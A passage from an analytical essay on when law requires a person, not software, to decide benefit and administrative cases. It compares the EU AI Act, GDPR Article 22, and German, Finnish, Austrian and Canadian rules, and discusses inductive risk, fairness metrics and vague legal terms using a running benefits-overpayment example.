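For courts, the Act's preamble goes further than Article 14. Recital 61 states that AI may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". No article of the Act repeats this statement, so its legal force is limited, but it shows where the legislators wanted a person to decide. The recital on benefits has no similar statement, although it acknowledges that claimants typically depend on the money and are vulnerable in relation to the authority.

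Judges and administrative officials do similar work. The European Commission describes a judge's core activity as applying the law to the facts of a case, which involves assessing the facts and interpreting the law. An official does the same when she decides whether losing €100 a month would be undue hardship for a particular claimant. Yet the Commission reads "judicial authority" as excluding administrative bodies, even those that decide cases in a court-like way, such as competition authorities. The distinction depends on which institution makes the decision, as it did in the French law of 1978.

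One justification is judicial independence. The agency's management may tell officials how to interpret "undue hardship", including through software. Judges are supposed to be free of such instructions, and a government that supplied the software for deciding cases could influence their judgments. Recital 61 mentions the rule of law and the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

Another justification is that courts have the last word, since the Commission notes that the decisions of administrative bodies remain subject to judicial review. If software refuses the waiver, the claimant can still go to court, but if software also replaced the judge, she might never reach a person with the power to help her. This is a decent reason to protect courts first. Protecting them does much less for claimants who never go to court, and someone who owes €1,800 may well decide that a lawsuit isn't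 worth the trouble. Neither justification implies that the agency's decisions involve fewer or easier value judgements.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending regulation known as the AI omnibus entered into force (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws.

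The agency may have even longer to comply. According to the general part of the European Commission's draft, systems already in use before a cut-off date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The draft, which predates the omnibus, gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026. Article 22, however, already applies to the agency's decisions.

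### When Article 14 and Article 22 disagree

Suppose that in January 2028 the agency installs a new AI system that assesses hardship and sends the letters itself. A trained official watches the figures, opens any file she likes, and can hold or reverse any letter or stop the system. If the agency can also undo mistakes before they do lasting harm, this arrangement may well satisfy Article 14. But it breaches Article 22 unless a law authorises the automated decisions, because nobody took part in deciding the cases she didn't open, even though she could have intervened in them.

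If the same system only makes recommendations, and officials read every file and reject any recommendation they disagree with, Article 22 no longer applies because people are making the decisions. The AI Act still applies in full because the system's purpose hasn't changed. By contrast, Article 22 covers the refusal on day 34, but the AI Act probably doesn't.

The AI Act leaves data protection law intact, so an agency subject to both must comply with both. A well-designed "stop" button doesn't excuse a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. Where Article 22 requires a person in each decision, it doesn't specify what that person must know or be able to do. The AI Act adds that an official who oversees the system must be competent, trained and free to disagree with it.

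## Which laws reserve discretion, or named decisions, for people?

Article 22 of the GDPR and the EU AI Act apply regardless of whether a decision calls for a value judgement, but some national laws on administrative procedure come closer to drawing that distinction. Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

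The word "may" gives the benefits agency discretion, but only once a case meets the conditions of the rule. A margin of assessment concerns the earlier question of whether the case meets a vague condition. German courts normally answer that question themselves, so if an official finds that a hardship is not "undue", a judge can simply disagree with her. In a few fields, the courts look only for certain errors, such as wrong facts or irrelevant considerations. Exam marking is a standard example, since a judge has not seen how the other candidates did.

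The finance committee of the German parliament, which proposed section 35a, reasoned that using discretion and assessing an individual case both require an act of human will. In *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht*, the legal scholars Ludwigs and Velling (2023) attribute the restriction to the view that machines cannot, or cannot yet, do justice to the individual case.

The requirement of a legal provision is meant to leave the choice of suitable procedures to lawmakers, so that an agency cannot authorise itself through an internal guideline. The provision can also serve as the authorising law that Article 22 requires. Authorities have made little use of the section. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's *Germany* (2026) lists notices for the broadcasting fee and vehicle registration as the few practical examples.

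If section 35a applied to the benefits agency, a legal provision could allow the software to refuse the waiver request that arrives on day 34, because comparing two dates involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The hardship decision would need an official, because the word "may" gives the agency discretion over whether to waive the debt.

Breaking the rule would also have different consequences for the two decisions. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that a breach of section 35a normally counts as a procedural error, which makes a decision unlawful but not void and may have no consequences. A court might therefore let the refusal on day 34 stand, since an official would have had to refuse too. If software uses discretion that the law reserves for people, the decision is also wrong in substance and could be void.

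### The looser rules for tax and benefits

Section 35a would not cover a real German benefits agency, because it excludes procedures under the Tax Code and the Social Code. Those codes have their own rules, in section 155(4) of the Tax Code and section 31a of Book X of the Social Code. Both permit full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Guckelberger (2024) points out in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that no further legal provision is necessary, so the administration itself has discretion over whether to automate.

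The finance committee's explanation suggests that the benefits rule is less permissive than its wording. According to Ludwigs and Velling, the committee thought that an official must handle any case that involves discretion or a margin of assessment, and any case in which a machine cannot apply the legal condition to the facts. Section 35a does not include the last ground. On this reading, the benefits rule reserves more value judgements for officials than section 35a does, despite its looser wording, because an official might have to decide whether hardship is undue even if courts would review her answer in full.

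However, that protection depends on what machines can do. In 2017 few agencies could have expected a program to read a claimant's letter and give a plausible opinion on her hardship. A language model can now do this in seconds, and the agency has to decide whether the opinion is good enough. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer regard the open wording as more adaptable to new technology. Anyone who wants a person to judge hardship, however capable machines become, will see this as a weakness.

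German authorities must also consider relevant facts that a party reports and the automated procedure would miss. If the claimant writes that the repayments would make her lose her flat, the software has to refer her case to an official. Taxpayers can use a special field in the tax return to ask for an official, but the other two codes do not specify how to raise such facts. A claimant who does not realise that her rent matters may not mention it.

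### Vague terms without discretion

If the legislature replaced "may waive" with "must waive", the agency would lose its discretion. If courts also fully reviewed how it applied "undue hardship", it would have no margin of assessment either. German lawyers call such a decision "bound" because the law allows only one outcome once the conditions are met. The wording of section 35a would then permit automation if a legal provision authorised it, even though somebody would still have to judge whether the hardship was undue.

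Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of a "prevailing public interest". Courts can fully review whether an authority has applied this term correctly, but authorities' algorithms cannot determine which interest prevails. Some scholars therefore want to extend the restriction to all demanding vague terms. They argue that lawmakers excluded margins of assessment because vague terms are complex, and that the terms are just as complex when courts review them in full.

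Ludwigs and Velling reply that this reading hardly fits the wording of section 35a and has no support in its drafting history. They also think the dispute matters less in practice, because complex cases will usually contain individual facts that the software would miss, so an official has to deal with them anyway.

The practical answer works better for unusual facts than for contested values. Suppose a claimant with an ordinary job, ordinary rent and complete records would have to give up her car to repay the debt. She has nothing to add to the file, but two officials who have read it might still disagree about whether her hardship is undue. A margin of assessment determines whether the agency or the court has the final say in such a dispute. Whether informed people disagree is a separate question, and vague terms remain hard to specify in advance in either case.

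### Discretion that becomes a rule

An agency can also remove its own discretion. For example, its managers might issue a guideline requiring officials to recover every debt from claimants who reported a job more than a month late. If such guidelines leave only one lawful outcome, German lawyers say discretion has shrunk to zero. Ludwigs and Velling consider such a decision bound in substance and therefore open to automation. Most scholars they cite agree, although Windoffer, a commentator on the Act, would keep the restriction.

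Ludwigs and Velling accept this only if discretion disappears for general reasons. It can also disappear because of the details of one case, for instance if recovery would be so harsh for a seriously ill claimant that only a waiver would be lawful. They doubt that software can establish this yet. Another exception is laws that indicate a normal outcome but leave room to depart from it, because someone still has to check whether the case is atypical.

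The agency cannot use a guideline to authorise automated decisions, because that requires a legal provision, but it can use one to remove the discretion that prevented them. The managers who wrote the guideline have then made the value judgement for all 10,000 cases, including the claimant's, without knowing anything about her. Section 35a does not settle whether people should make value judgements this way.

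### Arguments about keeping the restriction

Stegmüller, one of the critics Ludwigs and Velling cite, calls the restriction a massive brake on electronic government. In an older debate about automation, Zeidler argued in 1959 that an official decision requires a human act of will, which would have ruled out automated decisions altogether. Bull replied in 1964 that officials exercise their will when they choose to hand a procedure over to a machine. Ludwigs and Velling find this reply convincing for automation in general.

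Bull's reply could be extended to discretion, because an agency that decides in January how it will treat late reports has also exercised its will. A defender of section 35a could answer that discretion means responding to the case in hand, and that nobody in January knows what the claimant will write in June. This answer is good if cases vary in ways the agency could not foresee, but much weaker if the agency has seen thousands of similar files and would treat the next one the same way.

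Section 35a is also a general rule, so a more specific law can depart from it within the limits of the constitution. Ludwigs and Velling therefore describe it as "only" a warning. Parliament could, for example, pass a law allowing software to exercise discretion over overpayments.

Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 omits the restriction, so authorities there are freer to automate discretionary decisions. But the Act requires them to check regularly that their automated systems are appropriate, objective and cost-effective. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, they must also offer advice and hearings by non-digital means.

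Austria's general law on administrative procedure is much stricter, requiring a person to approve every written decision, even when a machine produces decisions in bulk. Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to a ministerial draft, describe an alternative in which ministers could designate matters suitable for full automation. Discretion or vague terms would not automatically rule a matter out. The notes cite scholars who think that software can exercise discretion if the authority fixes in advance how that discretion will be used.

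A 1987 ruling by Austria's Constitutional Court supports the Austrian notes. The court held that a decision need not be traceable to a will formed in a particular person's mind, provided that the authority controls the automated process. This is nearly the opposite of the German committee's reasoning. In return, the draft would let people opt out of automation at the start or object afterwards. An objection would cancel the automated decision and bring the case before an official. The draft led to a government bill, and Bundeskanzleramt's *AVG-Novelle Digitale Verwaltung* (2026), an impact assessment updated in May, gives 2026 as the expected year for the law to take effect.

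German reformers have concentrated on other parts of administrative procedure. The federal and state governments agreed in the *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda* (Bund und Länder, 2025) that many permits should count as granted if the authority has not responded within three months of receiving a complete application, even if nobody there has made a decision. The federal government planned to bring a bill with changes of this kind to cabinet in the last quarter of 2026 (Bundesregierung, 2026).

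The agenda would also restrict the objection procedure, in which an authority reconsiders its decision before the person can sue. From the end of 2027, the procedure would apply only where a statute expressly provides for it. That could remove an important safeguard, because an official who hears an objection can consider whether the decision was sensible as well as lawful, while courts generally do not remake discretionary choices. Benefit claimants would mostly be unaffected, since disputes about their benefits go to the social courts, which have their own code.

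### Case-by-case consideration in Finland

Section 53e of the Finnish Administrative Procedure Act, in force since May 2023, relies on neither discretion nor the intensity of judicial review. As Finnish Customs explains, an authority may automate a matter that needs no case-by-case consideration. It may also automate the rest of the process once an official has assessed the factors that do need it. (PRH, the Finnish Patent and Registration Office, joins the two conditions with "and" in its summary. They make more sense as alternatives, because a matter that needs no individual consideration leaves nothing for the official to assess.)

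Under the Finnish test, an official would probably have to assess the claimant's hardship whether the rule used "may" or "must". The test also lets the agency split her case between an official and software. An official could read the bank statements and decide that repayment would cause undue hardship and that the debt should be waived. The software could then calculate the amount, close the account and send the letter. Of the general laws discussed here, this one comes closest to reserving value-laden factors for people while letting agencies automate the work around them.

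But the two categories differ. If the claimant insists that she phoned the agency in March, an official may have to decide whether she is telling the truth. That takes individual consideration but no judgement of what is fair. Conversely, an agency can settle a contested question with a rule and then decide that no case requires individual consideration.

Finnish authorities make this assessment themselves, in advance. PRH bases its automated decisions on legislation or "established decisional practice", which might serve the same purpose as a German guideline. If officials have refused a waiver to every late reporter for ten years, the agency could treat such cases as routine in the eleventh. But Finnish authorities must publish a decision before they introduce an automated procedure, and Customs includes its reasons. An advocate for claimants could at least read and challenge the agency's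 reasons for thinking that late reports needed no individual attention.

Section 28 of the Swedish Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows one official, several officials jointly or an automated process to take a decision. Swedish law contains no such test, and section 28 does not exclude discretion, vague terms or refusals. A Swedish benefits agency could therefore rely on this general permission to automate both the deadline and the hardship decision, unless a special law required an official. Article 22 would still require suitable safeguards. The general permission lists none, so the agency would have to find them elsewhere in Swedish law.

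### Automatic approvals and human refusals

Finnish Customs issued about 3.76 million decisions in 2022 and automated 96% of them. Its software follows predefined rules and does not use AI that learns. The software may only give customers what they ask for, except that it may also reject some requests to invalidate an import declaration and handle matters that lapse because the customer did not act by a deadline. If Customs does not accept a declaration, it hears the customer and an official decides.

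Since January 2024 Customs has applied a similar rule to requests for review. The software may grant a request that presents a new claim or new evidence, but an official must issue any decision that refuses the request or departs from it. The general conditions of section 53e also apply, so a favourable outcome alone does not make a decision suitable for automation.

The difference exists mainly because a dissatisfied customer gets a person to consider her case by requesting a review. If a machine refused the request, she would lose the protection that the review was meant to provide. A customer who gets everything she wanted does not need that protection, and Customs concludes that data protection law does not require a person to handle her case. Customs treats decisions that concern another party differently, because a favourable answer for one party may harm the other.

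The benefits software can also do more harm by wrongly insisting on repayment of the €1,800 than by wrongly waiving it, because the loss falls on one person, who may be unable to pay her rent, rather than on the public. German authorities seem to recognise this too, since Ludwigs and Velling mention systems that send every refusal of a benefit or permission to an official.

The asymmetry has drawbacks when the decision involves contested values. The people a waiver might be unfair to are not parties to the claimant's case, so nobody is likely to complain about an unjustified one, and the agency would need to look for mistakes itself. One way to do this is to select some cases for manual processing through risk criteria and random checks, as customs does. An official who sees only the files that the software did not waive might also start to expect that each one deserves a refusal.

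If section 53e and the customs rule were combined, the software could waive debts covered by a clear rule, such as those caused by the agency's own typing errors. An official would have to assess any claimant's hardship that needed individual consideration, even if the answer was likely to be favourable. An official would also issue the refusal on day 34. There is nothing to weigh in that decision, but she could notice that the letter had spent five days in the wrong post room.

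### When the law names the decision

Other laws list particular decisions rather than general categories of judgement. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who work through apps, such as those for taxi rides and meal deliveries. Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk* summarises the directive as ensuring that humans take or review decisions with major consequences for working conditions. Article 10 requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other equally detrimental decision.

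Suppose the claimant's job, which she started in March, was delivering meals through an app. Once national law implements the directive, the platform will need a person to close her account, even if the only reason is that her average rating fell from 4.6 to 4.4, below the minimum of 4.5. The platform could not rely on the exceptions for contract or consent in Article 22. If it refuses to pay her for a delivery, Article 11 entitles her only to written reasons and a review on request. The pay dispute might involve a harder judgement about fairness, for instance if the restaurant was late and the customer had gone out, but the directive reserves the account decision for a person because of what she stands to lose.

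A list like this is easy to apply. Uber might have disputed that an automated suspension was "similarly significant", but it could hardly deny that it was a suspension. However, the list covers only platform work. The directive would protect the claimant's access to the app but not her benefit, although the agency's demand for €1,800 might well hurt her more than a two-day suspension. According to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026), the German government does not currently plan to extend the rules beyond platform work.

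Member states have until 2 December 2026 to transpose the directive into national law (Ius Laboris, *EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Germany was still drafting its law in May. In August, Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The Czech Republic had published a draft by then but expected its key provisions to apply only from January 2027, a month after the deadline.

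### Impact levels in Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as revised in June 2025, is an internal policy that requires federal departments to grade their automated systems by likely impact. A department answers a questionnaire about its system and gets a level from I to IV, based on factors that include the effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and how long those effects last. Level II effects are moderate and likely to be reversible and short-term, while level III effects are high, ongoing and difficult to reverse.

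The software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. The directive also covers systems that only assist an official, so its other requirements still apply if a department calls the software's answer a recommendation.

The overpayment software could be level II or level III. If the agency thinks it can refund €1,800 later, level II seems about right, and the software could decide contested questions of hardship alone. If the agency thinks some claimants will lose their homes before anyone corrects a mistake, level III is more plausible. The need for sign-off would then depend on a prediction about consequences, made by the same agency that would have to pay for the officials.

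The level is assigned to the whole system, whereas the German and Finnish tests can distinguish between kinds of decision. If a single program handled both deadlines and hardship and was rated level III, an official would also have to make the final decision on the request that arrived on day 34. The agency might avoid this by running the deadline check as a separate system, but the refusal would leave that claimant owing the same €1,800.

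## Can value-laden factors be specified in advance?

The German and Finnish statutes work only if somebody can tell, before the software handles any cases, which parts of a decision need a person. Some parts seem fairly easy to identify from the wording of the waiver rule. An official decides "fault" and "undue hardship", and the software handles the dates, sums and predictions. But the wording doesn't cover the value judgements people make when they decide how much evidence is enough, what the software should predict, and how its mistakes should fall on different groups.

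### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose the agency has already defined a claimant as at fault if she received the letter about reporting new jobs and then didn't report one. The claimant who started work in March says the letter never came. Whether it came is a question of fact, but nobody can now be certain of the answer. The software estimates a probability of 0.7 that she received it, based on her earlier replies and the post returned from her building. The agency has to decide whether that probability is high enough to make her repay.

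The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that accepting a hypothesis always involves values. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer should be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

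A little algebra shows how the seriousness of each mistake sets the standard of evidence. Let p be the probability that the claimant received the letter, C1 the cost of wrongly finding her at fault, and C2 the cost of wrongly excusing her. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the agency finds her at fault, it is mistaken with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it excuses her, the expected cost is p × C2. Finding fault has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, which rearranges to:

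p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If wrongly finding the claimant at fault is as bad as wrongly excusing her, the threshold is 0.5 and she has to repay. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8 and the agency excuses her on the same evidence.

Two officials could accept the figure of 0.7 and still disagree about the claimant, because they differ over how bad it is to blame an innocent person compared with losing €1,800 of public money. Proof that the letter had arrived would end their disagreement about the claimant, so in one sense the dispute is about a fact, but the agency has no such proof. A delivery record also wouldn't settle how to weigh the two harms.

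Programmers can make this choice without noticing. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that standard learning methods aim for accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. A programmer who never thinks about costs has therefore treated the two mistakes as equally bad. In Elkan's view, it can be right to act against the more likely answer, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

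The harm from an error can also vary from case to case. Wrongly finding fault does more harm to a claimant who would lose her flat than to one with savings, so an agency that followed the formula closely would require stronger evidence against the poorer claimant. Some officials would find this humane and others unfair. It would also make the finding on whether a letter arrived depend partly on the claimant's hardship.

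The harm a mistake would cause is still not evidence of what happened. However bad it would be to blame the claimant wrongly, that doesn't make it any less likely that she got the letter. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes values as having an indirect role when they help decide how much evidence is enough without counting as evidence themselves.

### Could the software just report a probability?

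One way to divide the work is to have the software report a probability, such as 0.7, and let people choose the threshold for acting on it. Critics of Rudner similarly argued that scientists should report how strong the evidence is and leave others to act on it. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is 0.7, and must have judged the evidence for it strong enough.

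This reply seems weak, since someone can offer an estimate without treating it as established. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that the criticism of Rudner was justified but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

Douglas argues more convincingly that people take inductive risks long before anyone calculates a probability. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined them for cancer. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 seven pathologists used new categories meant to make the job clearer, but they still disagreed and had to decide by majority vote.

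A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer than it may be, which puts the public at risk. One who classes them all as malignant may burden industry with unnecessary regulation. A regulator who receives only the totals can't revisit those choices. The 1990 count of such growths led Maine to relax its rules on dioxin.

The agency's probability has a similar history. To train the software, clerks might have labelled thousands of old files "letter received" or "letter not received". Some will be doubtful, perhaps because a neighbour signed for the envelope. If the clerks marked all the doubtful ones "received", the software will tend to give probabilities that are too high, and an official who carefully sets the threshold at 0.8 may never find out. Reporting a probability still helps because it leaves one important value judgement to people, but other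 value judgements may already have shaped the number.

### What should the software predict?

Many American health systems use software to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital to study one common product. The product was supposed to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

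The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. However, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year on average, partly because of unequal access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off where the software automatically selected people for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this difference would raise the Black share of the people selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

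They also trained new models to predict different things, and all performed reasonably well. But the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the original product would have passed a conventional test of validity, because cost is reliable and well measured.

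This was partly a technical mistake. If the hospital only wanted to find the sickest patients, cost was a poor measure of sickness, and everyone could have agreed on a better one. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and helped the researchers look for a better measure. But Obermeyer and colleagues also call predicting costs reasonable, since the programme was partly meant to save money, and how far a hospital should favour expensive patients over sick ones is a value judgement.

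A benefits agency would face the same problem with hardship, which no database records directly. If it trained software to predict missed repayments, a claimant who skips meals to pay €100 on time every month would appear to be coping, while one who ignores the demands would appear to be in hardship. Predicting rent arrears or food bank visits would give different results. The agency could instead train the software on officials' past findings of hardship, but the software would then learn whatever values those officials applied.

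### Fair to which group?

An agency might want its software to be equally fair to different groups of claimants, but there are several ways to measure fairness. One is calibration, which means that a score of 0.8 is right 80% of the time in each group. Another is balance, which compares claimants for whom the true answer is the same. Those who never received the letter should get the same average score in every group, and so should those who did receive it.

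Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a method can achieve calibration and both kinds of balance only if it predicts perfectly or if the thing it predicts is equally common in both groups. A method can approximately meet all three conditions only when one of these cases approximately holds.

For example, imagine 100 claimants in villages, where the post is reliable, and 100 in city flats, where it often goes missing. The software scores everyone either 0.8 or 0.2, and the scores are calibrated in both groups.

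| | Villages | City flats |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants with a score of 0.8 | 80 | 20 |
| of whom received the letter | 64 | 16 |
| Claimants with a score of 0.2 | 20 | 80 |
| of whom received the letter | 4 | 16 |

If the agency finds fault with everyone who scores 0.8, it wrongly blames 16 of the 32 villagers who never got the letter (50%), but only 4 of the 68 city claimants who never got it (about 6%). The agency could lower the villagers' scores to protect them, but then the same score would mean different things in the two groups.

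American researchers and journalists had a similar dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will be arrested again. Critics objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than White ones to get a high-risk label. Defenders replied that the scores were calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues note that both sides can be right because they were using different measures. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) adds that a tool without predictive bias can still affect groups unequally, depending on how and where people use it.

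The theorem also applies to scores that people assign, so replacing the software with officials would not avoid it. An official who signs off on one file at a time would see a villager with a score of 0.8 and probably wouldn't notice the unfairness, which appears only when someone compares the groups.

### When the wording runs out

A rule can also hide a value judgement in words that don't sound evaluative. Suppose claimants must report any "work". One claimant looks after a neighbour's child on Saturdays, and the neighbour buys groceries for her in return. Nobody at the agency is sure whether this is work.

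In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of rules "open texture". A rule against vehicles in a park clearly forbids ordinary cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids an electric toy car. Hart thought better drafting could never remove the problem completely, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts. Until someone brings a toy car to the park, they haven't decided whether children's fun matters more than quiet. Similarly, the people who wrote the reporting rule may never have considered whether they wanted to discourage favours between neighbours.

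Lon Fuller argued against Hart in 1958 that even apparently clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. His example was a working military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but hardly anyone would think a rule against vehicles in the park was meant for it. If Fuller is right, an agency can't safely assume that a case needs no judgement just because the rule's words fit it. Such exceptions are uncommon, though, and most claimants who report work have ordinary jobs.

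Laws that reserve "discretion" for people may not cover value-laden judgements, because the word has more than one meaning. In "The Model of Rules" (1967), Ronald Dworkin distinguished three. A sergeant ordered to choose his five most experienced men has discretion in the sense that he needs judgement to follow the order. An umpire has discretion in the sense that nobody can overrule him. A sergeant told to pick any five men he likes has discretion in a strong sense, because the order doesn't determine the choice.

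The German margin of assessment resembles the umpire's discretion. The word "may" in the waiver rule is closer to letting the sergeant pick any five men, although the agency must still have proper reasons. "Undue hardship" mainly calls for judgement in applying a standard, so a law that reserves only the strong kind of discretion for humans could leave that decision to software. But judgement doesn't always involve values. For example, a sergeant choosing his most experienced men may only be trying to remember who has been on the most patrols.

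### Can a checklist replace the word "negligent"?

Suppose the waiver rule referred to "negligent" claimants instead of claimants at fault. Like "fault", "negligent" is a thick word, meaning that it both describes and criticises. A programmer might hope to replace it with a list of facts.

The American judge Learned Hand tried something similar in 1947. Under his formula, a person who fails to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Opening a letter takes a minute, while ignoring it could easily lead to an overpayment of €1,800, so a claimant who leaves it unopened will usually be negligent. The formula sets out what to weigh, but if she is too depressed to face her post, someone still has to judge how heavy a burden opening the letter is for her.

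Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a word like "negligent" can be separated. R. M. Hare thought they could, so someone who rejected the criticism in the word could still learn which conduct it describes. John McDowell argued in 1981 that this person might learn the word's past uses but fail to predict new ones, because someone who doesn't understand the concern behind the word may see nothing that the cases have in common.

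In 2009, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka defended a version of the separation in which the descriptive part of a thick word may specify only a general type of feature, and people need an evaluation to work out which particular features count. "Negligent" might then mean roughly "wrong because of some failure to take care", without specifying which failures.

Their view and McDowell's both imply that a purely factual checklist may fail when the agency meets new kinds of case. Hare's view offers more hope of writing a good checklist, though someone would still have to decide whether to criticise the conduct it describes.

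Software trained on past decisions is in much the same position as McDowell's outsider. It might predict officials' findings very well as long as claimants keep making familiar mistakes. If the agency then starts sending its letters through an app, a claimant might miss one because her phone has no storage left. The software may still judge her case correctly, but McDowell's argument suggests that its success on the old cases is weaker evidence of this than it looks.

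If the agency tried to avoid the difficulty with a fixed rule, for instance that everyone who reports a job more than a month late is negligent, people who disagree about negligence would then disagree about whether a month was the right limit. Similarly, Gallie's idea of essentially contested concepts, which he applied to concepts like art and democracy, implies that a definition of democracy doesn't end the argument over the word, because the definition takes one side.

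### Four ways to specify the factors

An agency needs a usable rule for what to send to an official, and it could start with a list of sensitive attributes, like the GDPR's special categories. Such a list would send some files to an official unnecessarily. If a claimant must report a job within 14 days of leaving hospital, the software has to read her discharge date, which is health data, so her file would go to an official even though the only task is to count the days. The list would also miss the value judgement in the American health software, which already excluded race from its inputs. The problem there was the choice to predict costs, which a list of input attributes doesn't cover.

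The agency could also search the law for words such as "reasonable" and "undue". If claimants must report jobs within "a reasonable time", this method would send the case of someone who phones the next morning to a human, even though no informed person would call that unreasonable. It would miss the word "work", and so the case of the neighbour's groceries. It would also miss the 0.5 threshold, which appears only in the code.

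Persistent disagreement among informed people is closer to what "contested" means, but people can also disagree for reasons other than values. Douglas's seven pathologists were informed and still disagreed, though they were mainly trying to establish whether a growth was cancerous. Values may well have affected how they treated borderline slides, but better evidence would presumably have settled much of the dispute. An agency that went by disagreement alone would therefore reserve some hard factual questions for human sign-off.

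Relying on expert disagreement would also miss value judgements on which the experts agree. Before 2019 the health software industry widely accepted cost as the thing to predict, and Obermeyer and colleagues mention that the Society of Actuaries used it to judge the accuracy of ten leading algorithms. Patients were not asked, and they might have disagreed. Disagreement also takes time to appear, so it is of limited use for a new rule. An agency with enough old cases can measure disagreement statistically but must still decide whose opinions count as informed.

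Finally, the legislature could designate the reserved decisions. Elected lawmakers arguably have a better claim than programmers or officials to choose which judgements people should make, and anyone can look up which decisions the law reserves. But lawmakers can reserve a decision for reasons unrelated to values, as with the platform worker whose average rating falls below a fixed minimum. They can also miss value judgements made later, such as a supplier's choice of what "hardship" means in its training data. They may not even have agreed on what "undue" meant when they voted for it.

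Combining these four methods would miss fewer contested cases than using any one of them, but it would also send more routine cases to officials, because each method adds its own false alarms. The choice between missing a contested case and wasting an official's time is another example of inductive risk, with its own C1 and C2.

### If every factor involves values

If Rudner was right, even the refusal on day 34 involves a value judgement, because a clerk might have misread the postmark and someone has decided how carefully to check. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that machine-learning systems are value-laden in ways similar to human decisions, because designing them requires trade-offs. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) finds that a conclusion about how well models can predict people's lives is value-laden too. Governments may make less effective policies if researchers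 wrongly conclude that prediction works badly, and may misallocate public resources if researchers wrongly conclude that it works well. If so, a law that reserved every value-laden factor for people would reserve every factor, and would not help to draw a line between automated and human judgement.

This is a good objection to any test for whether values are present, but it is less damaging to a test of how much they matter. Douglas limits her claim to decisions where a mistake has consequences beyond science. For those decisions, the threshold formula shows how much each depends on the disputed values.

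Suppose informed people disagree about how much worse it is to blame an innocent claimant than to excuse one who received the letter. Their views range from equally bad to four times as bad, so the probability of receipt they would require before finding a claimant at fault ranges from 0.5 to 0.8. At a probability of 0.97, they would all find her at fault. Someone would have to think that wrongly blaming her was more than 32 times as bad to excuse her. At 0.3, they would all excuse her. At 0.7, they would disagree, and only those who put the ratio above about 2.3 would excuse her.

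The same value judgement enters all three cases, but it affects the outcome only in the last one. So we can distinguish cases both by how much they depend on values and by whether there is a live dispute, even if no factor is completely free of values. The day-34 refusal is an easy case, because nobody seriously proposes a standard of checking under which a clearly legible postmark would be too uncertain.

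This reply requires a probability that people can trust and some idea of the range of reasonable opinion. Neither is easy to get for "undue hardship", where there may be no hidden fact to assign a probability to. It also changes what the agency has to specify. Whether the claimant received the letter is the same factor at a probability of 0.97 as at 0.7, so the agency can't use a list of factors written in January to decide which of those two files needs an official.

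## Can software pick out the contested cases for human review?

Software might succeed where a list of factors fails, because it calculates a probability for each file as it arrives. The agency could let the software decide most files and refer the rest to an official. The standard method is to refer files for which the software's confidence is low.

### Referral by confidence

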